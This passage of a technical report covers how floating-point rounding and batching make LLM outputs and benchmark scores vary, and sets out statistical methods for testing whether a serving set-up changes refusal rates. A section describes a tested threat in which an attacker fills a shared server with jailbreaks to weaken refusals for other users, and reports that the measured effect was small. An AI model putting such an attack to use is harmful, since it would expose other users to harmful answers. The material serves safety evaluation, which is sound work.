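Even a small risk at each token adds up over a long answer. If the chance of diverging at any token is q, and is the same throughout, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays identical is

(1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Length of answer | Identical if q = 0.1% | Identical if q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99% |
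| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 37% |

The risk of divergence varies from token to token. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then split at a place name. The formula still helps explain why a one-sentence reply usually comes out the same each time, while a reasoning model, which may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, almost never produces exactly the same text twice.

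Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 500 maths problems in twelve different set-ups. In BF16, the twelve outputs differed on 99.6% of the problems, and the first difference came at token 65 on average. In FP16, 86% diverged, at token 395 on average, and in FP32, 5.8% diverged, at about token 1,826. An average of 65 tokens corresponds to a risk of about 1.5% per token that at least one of the twelve runs diverges.

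A change in an answer's wording does not necessarily make the answer worse. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measured divergences in two small models on a single GPU and found that they became more common as answers grew longer, but cautions that these divergences do not show how often an answer's correctness changes. Measuring that requires a test with scored answers.

### What happens to test scores

Researchers noticed unstable scores before they could explain them well. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each test was run ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tests, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

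The chosen answers varied much less between runs than the wording. On questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions, but its full text was identical for only 46%. On the harder college mathematics questions, it chose the same answer every time for only half of them and never wrote the same text in all ten runs. Across the models and tests, longer answers tended to agree less between runs.

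These models ran on hosted services, so Atil and colleagues could not see whether the batch size, hardware or software had changed between runs. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its results were fully repeatable. This fits Thinking Machines' later diagnosis, but it does not show which optimisation caused the variation.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models. Two write out long chains of reasoning (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and two do not (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Each model ran in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (Nvidia's A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32, always with greedy decoding. The tests included AIME'24, a 2024 mathematics competition, and MATH500, the set of 500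 maths problems. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

| Test and format | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 1.92 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 9.15 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 1.30 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.74 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
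| MATH500 in BF16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three questions. If a model had a 45% chance of getting each question right and every configuration amounted to a fresh attempt at the exam, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. So in BF16, changing the configuration could alter this model's score about as much as a fresh attempt would. MATH500 has almost 17 times as many questions, so gains and losses cancel out more and the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

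In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got between 11 and 16 AIME'24 questions right (36.7% to 53.3%) across six configurations that differed only in batch size and whether they used two or four A100s. In FP32, it got 13 right (43.3%) in all six. A developer using BF16 could therefore report an improvement of five questions after changing only the batch size and the number of GPUs.

Answer length varied even more. In BF16, the standard deviation of answer length on a single AIME'24 question averaged about 9,200 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In FP32 it was zero for both. Part of the difference between the models arose because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. This variation matters as much as the score to anyone who pays by the token or is testing whether a model has learned to reason more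 briefly.

FP16 did not always give steadier scores than BF16. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16. This is weak evidence that FP16 is worse for that model, because a standard deviation estimated from twelve scores is uncertain by about a fifth. Smaller rounding errors don't guarantee steadier scores, because once two chains of reasoning diverge, their final answers can differ however small the original error was.

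A model's score can also stay the same when its output text changes. In FP16, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output text varied across the twelve configurations for 73% of the AIME'24 questions, but its score was the same in all twelve.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for the hardware choices that cause the most variation, using token probabilities because the scores showed no clear pattern. The probabilities varied slightly more on A100s than on L40Ss. Using four GPUs usually caused more variation than using two on the L40S, but often less on the A100. Smaller batches generally caused more variation than larger ones, whereas Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues compared runs across GPU types and GPU counts, while Fu and colleagues repeated runs on one GPU, so their results do not support a general rule about which batch size causes the least variation.

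### Sampling at other temperatures

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a small change in probability can change which token it picks. When the probability of "know" fell from 49.75% to 46.64%, a greedy decoder went from always choosing it to never choosing it. A server that samples at temperature 1 would choose it only about 3 percentage points less often.

Sampling therefore makes individual texts less repeatable, but it also makes the distribution of answers less sensitive to rounding. Fixing the seed does not restore identical texts. Suppose the server draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "know" if the number is below 0.4975. If the cut-off moves to 0.4664, any draw between the two values will produce a different token, and the rest of the text will depend on that token.

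Small changes in next-token probabilities can still add up over a long answer. If rounding changed the distribution of each next token by an average of 0.01 percentage points, the distributions of complete 1,000-token answers could differ by up to 10 percentage points. The actual difference would usually be smaller, because changes that favour one kind of answer would partly cancel changes that favour another.

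To test how average scores change under sampling, Yuan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the AIME'24 questions at temperature 0.7, with 16 or 64 attempts at each question, in the same six A100 configurations as before.

| Method | Scores in BF16 | Scores in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per question | 36.7% to 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Average of 16 sampled answers | 53.1% to 56.9% | 53.1% to 56.3% |
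| Average of 64 sampled answers | 54.2% to 55.2% | 53.4% to 55.6% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that limited precision adds variance to sampled scores as well, and that BF16 may need more attempts than FP32 to reach the same confidence. The results for this model support that only modestly. With 64 attempts, scores varied less in BF16 than in FP32. Both formats had standard deviations below 1.1 points, and random draws alone could produce one that large. Any effect of BF16 on the model's average ability was too small for this test to detect.

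A repeatable result may also be unrepresentative. With greedy decoding in FP32, the model scored 43.3% every time, about 11 points below its average score with sampling. A tester who ran only the greedy test would underestimate the model, however often they repeated it.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, use this kind of gap to argue against making identical outputs the main goal. They reason that a model defines a distribution over answers, and that a single greedy answer doesn't show the rare harmful ones that users who sample will eventually get. They want providers to keep the distribution stable across hardware and batch sizes instead. This is persuasive advice about what to measure, since a refusal rate from one greedy answer per prompt may not match the rate users see at temperature 1. But identical outputs are still useful for finding faults. If a server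 is supposed to return the same text every time, a single changed token shows that something is different, whereas detecting a small change in a distribution takes many samples.

### Larger and mixture-of-experts models

Yuan and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights and note that models above 70 billion might behave differently. Fu and colleagues found no clear effect of size across four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion weights, but the largest models are far larger than that.

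Many large models are *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot among those chosen, a rounding difference could send the token to a different expert. The token's calculation would then use different weights, which could change the logits by much more than rounding usually does.

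Verma tested for this effect by running one prompt in several batch contexts and counting how many different texts greedy decoding produced. In the first sweep, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four texts and the conventional Qwen3-8B produced two. The difference shrank when Verma repeated the sweep five times.

| Model | Type | Different texts per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | conventional | 1 |
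| Qwen3-14B | conventional | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

The mixture-of-experts models varied at least as much as the conventional ones, but the comparison is small and the models also differ in size, training and software. Verma did not record which experts the tokens went to, so something other than expert routing may have caused the extra texts from gpt-oss-20b.

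The Feynman test is the clearest result for a large model. It used Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for each token. The test shows that batch size can often change such a model's answers, and that fixing the order of addition can make them identical again. It does not show whether the router, which chooses the experts, made the problem worse. Testing that would require recording the chosen experts in runs that differ only in batch size, then checking whether the texts diverge where the choices differ.

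## How to compare two set-ups on the same prompts

Rounding changes the wording of many answers, but it may have little effect on decisions such as whether to refuse. Anyone who can run both set-ups can check this by sending them the same prompts, labelling each answer as a refusal or not, and comparing the labels prompt by prompt.

### Counting the flips

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to both set-ups, collects one greedy answer to each, and has a judge label every answer.

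| | Served: refused | Served: complied |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: refused | 900 | 30 |
| Reference: complied | 10 | 60 |

The served set-up lost 30 refusals and gained 10, which makes 40 flips. If b is the number lost, c the number gained and n the number of prompts, then

churn = (b + c) / n = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

shift = (c − b) / n = −20 / 1,000 = −2 percentage points

The refusal rate fell from 93% to 91%. To see whether chance could explain the fall, the tester can use a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It needs only the 40 flips, because the other 960 prompts got the same label in both set-ups. If the change of set-up had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p-value* is the probability that 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10:

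p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{10} C(40, k) / 2^40 ≈ 0.002

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 40. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this exact test to check whether cheaper versions of a model score lower on benchmarks. They test in only one direction, which halves the p-value, because they are looking only for losses. A test of refusals should usually cover both directions, since extra refusals of harmless requests are also a fault.

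Pairing the labels makes the comparison much more sensitive. A reader who saw only the two rates, 93% and 91%, would have to treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval would run from −4.4 to +0.4, which includes zero. The paired standard error is

√( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ) ≈ 0.63 points

This gives an interval of about −3.2 to −0.8.

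The tester can also get an interval by *bootstrapping*, which needs no formula. A program draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's two labels together, and computes the shift. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the test set contains several rewrites of each question, the program should draw each question with all its rewrites, because they tend to flip together. Kaya (2026) did this for a benchmark with 120 questions in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

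A test on all the prompts together can miss a fault that affects only one category, such as requests about nerve agents. But testing 20 categories separately at the usual 5% threshold would raise one false alarm on average. Kübler and colleagues suggest finding the category with the most lopsided flips, then simulating fair coin tosses in every category to see how lopsided the worst one would be by chance.

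### No significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose another tester uses only 100 prompts and finds that 3 are no longer refused and 1 is newly refused. The shift is again −2 points, but p is about 0.6. The 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +2 points, so the data are compatible with a large loss of refusals. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference, so reporting "no significant effect" here would not show that the set-ups refuse equally often.

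To show that two set-ups are equivalent, the tester must choose a margin, m, before seeing the results and then show that the shift lies within it. The usual check is whether the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a fall of more than m and one against a rise of more than m. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the 90% interval is about −3.0 to −1.0. The set-ups are therefore equivalent within 5 points, the margin Kaya uses, even though the difference is statistically significant. They are not equivalent within 1 point. With 100 prompts, the 90% interval extends to about −5.3, so the tester can show neither a difference nor equivalence within 5 points.

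When failures are rare, a small margin in percentage points can allow a large relative increase in failures. If a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, a margin of 1 percentage point allows harmful answers to rise from 2% to 3% of the total, a 50% increase. Stating the margin as a ratio would make this clear.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found no overall effect from the mix of requests in a batch, but rightly adds that the test could detect only shifts of about 4.7 points or more.

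The number of prompts a tester needs depends on the churn as well as on the shift. From Kübler and colleagues' formula, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of detecting a fall of size δ if

n ≈ churn × (3.29 / δ)²

With 4% churn, detecting a 1-point fall takes about 4,300 prompts, and detecting a 0.2-point fall takes about 108,000. With 10% churn, detecting a 1-point fall takes about 10,800 prompts, because more flips in both directions make the same net change harder to detect.

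### The null comparison

If churn is 4%, some or all of it may be ordinary instability rather than an effect of the new set-up. The tester can find out how much by running a *null comparison*, which is the same test on a change that should have no effect.

Kübler and colleagues ran several such comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions. They compared a BF16 reference on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with four set-ups that should have been equivalent, and also with quantised ones. The table includes two of the quantised set-ups, one with 8-bit weights and one with the original weights but an 8-bit KV cache and 8-bit attention. The p-values are from tests for a fall in the score.

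| Change from the reference | Churn | Shift in score, points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different serving software | 2.8% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit build | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit KV cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |

Up to 2.8% of answers flipped between right and wrong after a change that should have made no difference. The two quantised set-ups had almost the same churn (the share of answers that flipped), but only one scored measurably worse. Churn is also an unreliable way to rank set-ups across models: an 8-bit build of the larger Llama-3.3-70B flipped only 4.2% of answers and still lost a significant 0.61 points.

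Running the same set-up twice is often too easy a null. On Kaya's machine, repeated runs of the same weights gave identical text, so no refusal labels changed. Kaya therefore used an 8-bit build as the null, which changed 3% to 10% of the labels, depending on the model, without a significant net shift. This kind of null disturbs the rounding, as does the change under test. It still needs checking, because a clear net shift would mean that either the supposedly harmless change was not harmless or the test has a fault.

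Random sampling causes churn even between two runs of the same set-up. If the model refuses prompt x with probability r(x), two independent answers get different labels with probability 2r(x)(1 − r(x)). For example, if a model always refuses 90% of the prompts and refuses each of the others half the time, two runs will disagree on 5% of prompts on average.

Individual flips still matter for a claim that no prompt ever gets a harmful answer. A tester who finds a flip on a dangerous prompt should collect many answers to that prompt from both set-ups, to find out whether the probability of a harmful answer changed or the reference set-up would sometimes have complied too.

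### Errors in the labels

All of this arithmetic assumes that the labels are correct. In most large tests, the labels come from another language model or from a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help". Both make mistakes, which can hide real flips and create false ones.

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, and that s and f are the same for both set-ups. Then

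measured shift = (s − f) × true shift

If a judge flags 60% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, a true rise of 5 points in the rate of harmful answers appears as 2.9 points. A tester using this judge and a 3-point equivalence margin could therefore pass the served model despite the 5-point rise.

If the judge's errors differ between set-ups, they can create an apparent shift where there is none. This could happen if one set-up produces longer answers and the tester cuts all answers off at the same length. Kaya cut answers off at 128 tokens and compared an automated judge's verdicts with human labels. For one of the three models, 21.1% of answers were harmful according to the judge and 38.3% according to the human labels. Many answers began with a caution and had started to comply when they reached the limit. The judge tended to count an answer as harmful only if the harmful content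 was present, while the human labels also treated answers as harmful if they had clearly begun to supply it. The judge and the labels disagreed on 27.9% of the answers that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it. One remedy is to repeat part of the test with a higher limit, as Kaya did with 384 tokens on 150 prompts, and see whether the shift changes.

When flips are rare, false ones can outnumber real ones. Kadadekar's automated scoring produced 63 candidate flips after changes in batch size. A human reviewer accepted only 17 of them, which brought the estimated flip rate down to about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting two refusals in different words as a flip. There was only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

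Reading only the flips that the judge reported removes false ones but cannot find real ones it missed. Kaya's design therefore adds a random sample of the prompts on which the judge gave both answers the same label. Kaya reviewed the answers himself. He saw the two answers to each prompt in random order and did not know which build had written which. For one model, the judge had labelled both answers harmless on 393 of 562 prompts, and Kaya read 25 of those pairs. Each pair therefore represented about 16 prompts, so one missed flip among the 25 would change the estimated churn by almost 3 percentage points. Estimates from such a sample are less biased than the judge's but have much wider intervals.

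### How many trials rare failures take

If a model fails with probability q on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, the largest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures at 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
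| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A run of 3,000 trials with no harmful answers is thus compatible with a rate of 1,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests. The choice of trials also matters. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts support the 0.1% limit for the average over those 300 prompts, but the tester learns much less about other prompts than from single answers to 3,000 different ones.

By the same formula, a tester needs about 1,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip at Kadadekar's rate of 0.16%. One flip is not enough to establish a shift, because the exact two-sided test gives p below 0.05 only with six or more flips, even if they all go in the same direction. A 95% chance of seeing at least six flips requires about 6,600 prompts.

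Testers can run fewer prompts by choosing those whose answers are likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a set of 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 never changed between right and wrong. Removing those almost halved the test but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit build caused. In a test of refusals, this method would remove prompts that the model always refuses, and a serious fault, such as a missing system prompt, might affect exactly those. A tester could therefore keep a random sample of them. The flip rate on the reduced set also overstates the rate on the full set.

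### What closeness of probabilities can guarantee

A tester who can read the probabilities that both set-ups give to each token may hope to do without labels. The relevant measure is the distance d(x) introduced earlier, which statisticians call the *total variation distance*. As Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, it equals the largest difference in probability that the set-ups give to any collection of answers. "All answers that a judge would call refusals" is one such collection, so

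|r_served(x) − r_reference(x)| ≤ d(x)

The distance between whole answers is at most the sum of the distances between next-token distributions, a result that *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) states as

d(x) ≤ d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n

where d_t is the distance at token t, averaged over the beginnings that the reference would write. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a different problem by replacing one token at a time. Imagine a model that writes its first k tokens with the reference set-up and the rest with the served one. With k = 0 it is the served model, and with k = n it is the reference. Raising k by one changes how the model writes a single token, so it moves the distribution of answers by at most the average distance at that token. Adding up the n steps gives the bound.

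With a distance of 0.0001 at every token, the refusal rate on a prompt could therefore change by up to 20 percentage points over a 2,000-token answer. To guarantee a change of at most 1 point over the same length, the tester would need a distance of 0.000005 per token. BF16 arithmetic is far too coarse for that at a close call, where one rounding step can move a probability by about 3 points. Seven close calls in an answer are enough to bring the possible change to about 20 points.

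The worst case can nearly happen. Suppose the served set-up gives a probability of 0.0001 at every step to a token that starts a harmful passage, and the reference never produces that token. Over 2,000 tokens, that token would appear in 18% of the served model's answers. Small errors usually partly cancel, and another measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, takes some account of this. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two set-ups' probabilities, and it adds up exactly from token to token. By Pinsker's inequality, d(x) is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If each of the 2,000 tokens were an even choice between two words, and the change of set-up moved each probability by 0.0001, the inequality would limit the change in any rate to less than half a percentage point. But the KL divergence is infinite if the reference can produce a token that the served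 set-up cannot. Price and colleagues note that this can happen when the two set-ups merely keep different numbers of top tokens for sampling.

The simple bound is more useful for short answers. If the first 50 tokens settle whether the model refuses, a distance of 0.0001 per token limits the change in the refusal rate to half a percentage point. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, the same distance allows a change of up to 100 percentage points. With greedy decoding, the bound rarely helps at any length, because the distance at a near tie jumps from 0 to 1.

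Price and colleagues avoid adding up worst cases by estimating d(x) directly. The tester draws whole answers from the reference, computes each answer's probability under both set-ups, and averages

max(0, 1 − p_served(y|x) / p_reference(y|x))

About 740 answers are enough to estimate the distance to within 5 points with 95% confidence, however long the answers are. The tester can spread them over many randomly chosen prompts to estimate the average distance, which puts an upper limit on how much any behaviour's average rate can shift.

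This method also needs a null comparison, because the estimated distance between a set-up and itself is above zero. The probabilities vary with the batch, and this noise does not cancel because the formula counts differences in only one direction. Price and colleagues repeated their queries and averaged the probabilities. The estimated distance kept shrinking towards this noise level for two attention settings that in fact ran the same kernel, but settled at a positive value for two different kernels.

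### Where the variation in a score comes from

A reported refusal rate of 95% would have been different with new random draws, other prompts or another machine. Each of these sources of variation requires a different remedy.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. *Prediction noise* comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* from the choice of questions. For refusals, the variance of a single label is

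Var(label) = average of r(x)(1 − r(x)) + variance of r(x) between prompts

In the earlier example, where the model always refuses 90% of prompts and refuses the rest half the time, randomness in the answers contributes 0.025 to the variance and differences between prompts contribute 0.0225. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is 0.69 points. Ten answers per prompt reduce it to 0.50, but more answers cannot bring it below 0.47, because they don't reduce the variance from differences between prompts.

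Paired comparisons remove most of this data noise because both set-ups answer the same easy and hard prompts. If r(x) is the same in both, only prediction noise remains in the shift, and averaging ten answers per prompt instead of one reduces the shift's standard error from 0.71 points to 0.22. Wang found a similar gain when comparing different models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, but only by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

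The serving configuration adds a third source. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the model's true score between configurations, and let v be the variance of a score from one attempt at each question. If the tester averages K attempts per question, the variance of the scores across configurations is

s_K² = σ_c² + v/K

More attempts shrink only the second term, so results for two values of K are enough to separate the two terms. Yuan and colleagues report the spread of AIME'24 scores over six configurations for both 16 and 64 sampled attempts, which gives σ_c² = (4s_64² − s_16²)/3. In BF16, σ_c is about 0.5 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the two Qwen-based models, the estimate of σ_c² is negative, which counts as zero. These estimates are rough because they come from only six configurations, but they suggest that the configuration had a small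 effect on average scores under sampling.

Even a small effect of this kind limits how far adding prompts can reduce the error. If σ_c is 0.5 points and the tester uses one configuration, going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the reported rate from 0.85 points to 0.55. A calculation that ignored the configuration effect would give 0.22. To get below 0.5 points, the tester has to average over several configurations. This applies to a provider with a large and changing pool of machines. When there are only two set-ups to compare, the difference between them is the shift itself, so the tester should report it rather than average over it.

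*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this approach to prompt wording, temperature and the choice of judge. Messing runs a small pilot in which every judge labels every answer under every wording, estimates the variance from each source, and then calculates which additions would reduce the error most. His model has no separate term for hardware or batch size, but a tester could add one by running the pilot prompts on several configurations.

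In a pilot with 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers contributed another 16.7%. Prompt wording and repeated calls contributed less than 0.5% each. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only about 5% more and took 120 times as many calls as using one judge and one wording.

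If a judge is equally strict with both set-ups, its strictness affects the reported refusal rate much more than it affects the measured difference between the set-ups, because most of the effect cancels in a paired comparison. A tester with a small budget can therefore use one judge to compare two set-ups, provided that a human checks whether the judge treats answers from both set-ups alike. The tester would need several judges to publish a refusal rate that others will compare with their own.

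## Does batching change refusals?

Batching can change whether a model refuses a harmful request, but in tests so far it has rarely done so. Most of the evidence comes from one independent researcher, Kadadekar, whose May 2026 paper combines four studies. The first suggested that batching was a particular problem for safety, but the later ones corrected much of that.

### Three small models

Kadadekar first tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, all in FP16 with greedy decoding. Each model ran each prompt by itself and then in batches of 2 to 32, and a program labelled the answers by looking for set phrases or answer letters. The labels changed on 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of capability tests, which measure knowledge and reasoning.

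*Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), the revised report on this study, tests safety with four kinds of prompt: openly harmful requests, jailbreaks (harmful requests written to get past a refusal), questions that test for social bias, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of the flips are therefore different answers to a question about stereotypes rather than changes in whether the model refuses a harmful request.

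Many of the flips were also labelling errors. The program did not recognise curly apostrophes, which produced five false flips, and the human review kept only 17 of 63 candidates (27%). Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), which summarises the research behind the paper, gives an automated flip rate of 0.6%. The corrected rate of about 0.16% matches 27% of that figure, so it is an estimate rather than a count.

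The review also weakens the comparison with capability tests. If only 27% of the safety flips were real, the safety flip rate falls from 0.51% to 0.14%, the same as the capability rate. Capability labels are probably more reliable, because the program only has to find the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Labelling errors could therefore explain the whole excess on safety prompts.

A second run on 187 prompts per model again found about four times as many safety flips as capability flips (1.68% against 0.42%). But Kadadekar chose these prompts because they had flipped or scored near the borderline in the first run, and labelled the answers with a corrected version of the same program. The run shows that borderline prompts flip more often than others, and is only weak evidence that safety behaviour is more fragile than capability.

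### Fifteen models

The second study used more models, and the excess disappeared. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the flip rates for two groups of models, separately and combined.

| Models | Safety flips | Capability flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Next 8 | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

Safety flip rates differed considerably between models, with none in TinyLlama and 2.39% in Phi-2. A low rate doesn't always mean a model refuses reliably. SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 25 prompts to begin with, so it had few refusals to lose.

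The type of alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse, did not predict the flip rate. It had a significant effect in an earlier analysis of seven models (p = 0.008), but three of the four training types had only one model each. With at least three models of each type, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.942), and the average flip rates of the four types were within 0.28 points of each other.

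How often batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor of its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909 across the 15 models. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label cannot flip unless the text changes. The measure is still useful for screening, since comparing texts requires no judge. Banterhearts suggests that if more than 15% of a model's texts change, its safety flip rate is likely to exceed 1%. That threshold comes from the same 15 models, and nobody has yet checked it on others.

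The two studies also differed in the direction of most flips. After the apostrophe correction, the first study had 26 flips towards less safe answers and 18 towards safer ones, a split that could easily arise by chance. The second had 81 flips from refusal to compliance and 159 from compliance to refusal. Some prompts may have been counted more than once because they flipped at several batch sizes, which would make the second split look more certain than it is. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect batching to make models less safe in general.

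### Do the other requests matter?

On a shared server, an attacker could send many jailbreaks in the hope of making the model less likely to refuse other users' harmful requests. Kadadekar's third study tested this with the original three small models. The study ran each of 468 safety prompts alone and alongside seven other requests, which were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or requests that the model firmly refuses. The next table shows the rate of safe answers for the three models combined, using figures from Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026).

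| Kind of prompt | Answers per condition | Alone | With 7 harmless requests | With 7 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 300 | 81.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Jailbreak | 360 | 55.6% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Social bias | 594 | 87.7% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 150 | 51.3% | 50.0% | 48.7% |

For openly harmful requests, the difference is one answer in 300. Jailbreaks in the same batch affected these requests no more than harmless requests did.

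Kadadekar reports no aggregate effect because McNemar tests on each model separately found no significant differences. These tests had almost no chance of finding any. The exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six flips, and eleven of the twelve comparisons between prompts run alone and in a batch had only two to five. The twelfth had six, but they split five to one, which was not significant.

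Across the three models combined, most flips were towards less safe answers. In three of the four batch conditions, 28 of 31 flips went that way, and the imbalance was significant in each condition. The paper leaves the fourth condition out of this count. Including its eight flips towards less safe answers and three towards safer ones brings the total to 36 of 42. The rate of safe answers was 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower in batches, and none of the four intervals included zero. All four intervals lay well within Kadadekar's equivalence margin of 3 points, so the effect was small, but "no aggregate effect" is too strong.

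There are also reasons to doubt the direction of the flips. Kadadekar added the test for it only after seeing the data. All four conditions were compared with the same set of answers from prompts run alone, so one unusual answer in that set could produce up to four flips. According to the paper's appendix, a language model judged the answers, but according to the detailed report, only the labelling program did. In the first study, most of the flips that a human reviewed were false.

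The study's largest weakness is that many prompts may never have shared a batch with the intended requests. Kadadekar sent the requests together, but vLLM decided which to process together. Checks confirmed the intended batch in only 2,466 of 11,151 cases, or 22.1%. If all the other prompts ran alone, then

measured effect = 0.221 × true effect

A true fall of 10 points in the refusal rate would then appear as a fall of 2.2 points. Banterhearts calculates that the true fall would have to be about 21 points for the measured fall to reach 4.7 points, the study's stated sensitivity.

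The study could detect effects much smaller than 4.7 points, because that figure comes from a formula for two unrelated groups of 1,404 answers, whereas Kadadekar compared answers to the same prompts. The lowest of the four intervals extends to a fall of about 1.2 points. Dividing by 0.221, the share of prompts confirmed to have shared a batch, gives a fall of about 5.4 points among those prompts. This figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every unconfirmed prompt ran alone, and answers took longer on average in the batch conditions. A very large effect from other users' requests is therefore unlikely for these models, but an effect of a few points remains possible.

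### Removing the effect of batch size

To find out whether rounding caused the flips, Kadadekar reran 55 candidates from the first study on an Nvidia H100, once with standard vLLM and once in its batch-invariant mode.

| Mode | Labels flipped | Texts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

The texts are stronger evidence than the labels here, because a faulty labelling program cannot explain why all 55 became identical. For these prompts, the flips depended on the ordinary kernels. If another effect of sharing a server had caused them, such as one request's text leaking into another's, they would probably have persisted in batch-invariant mode.

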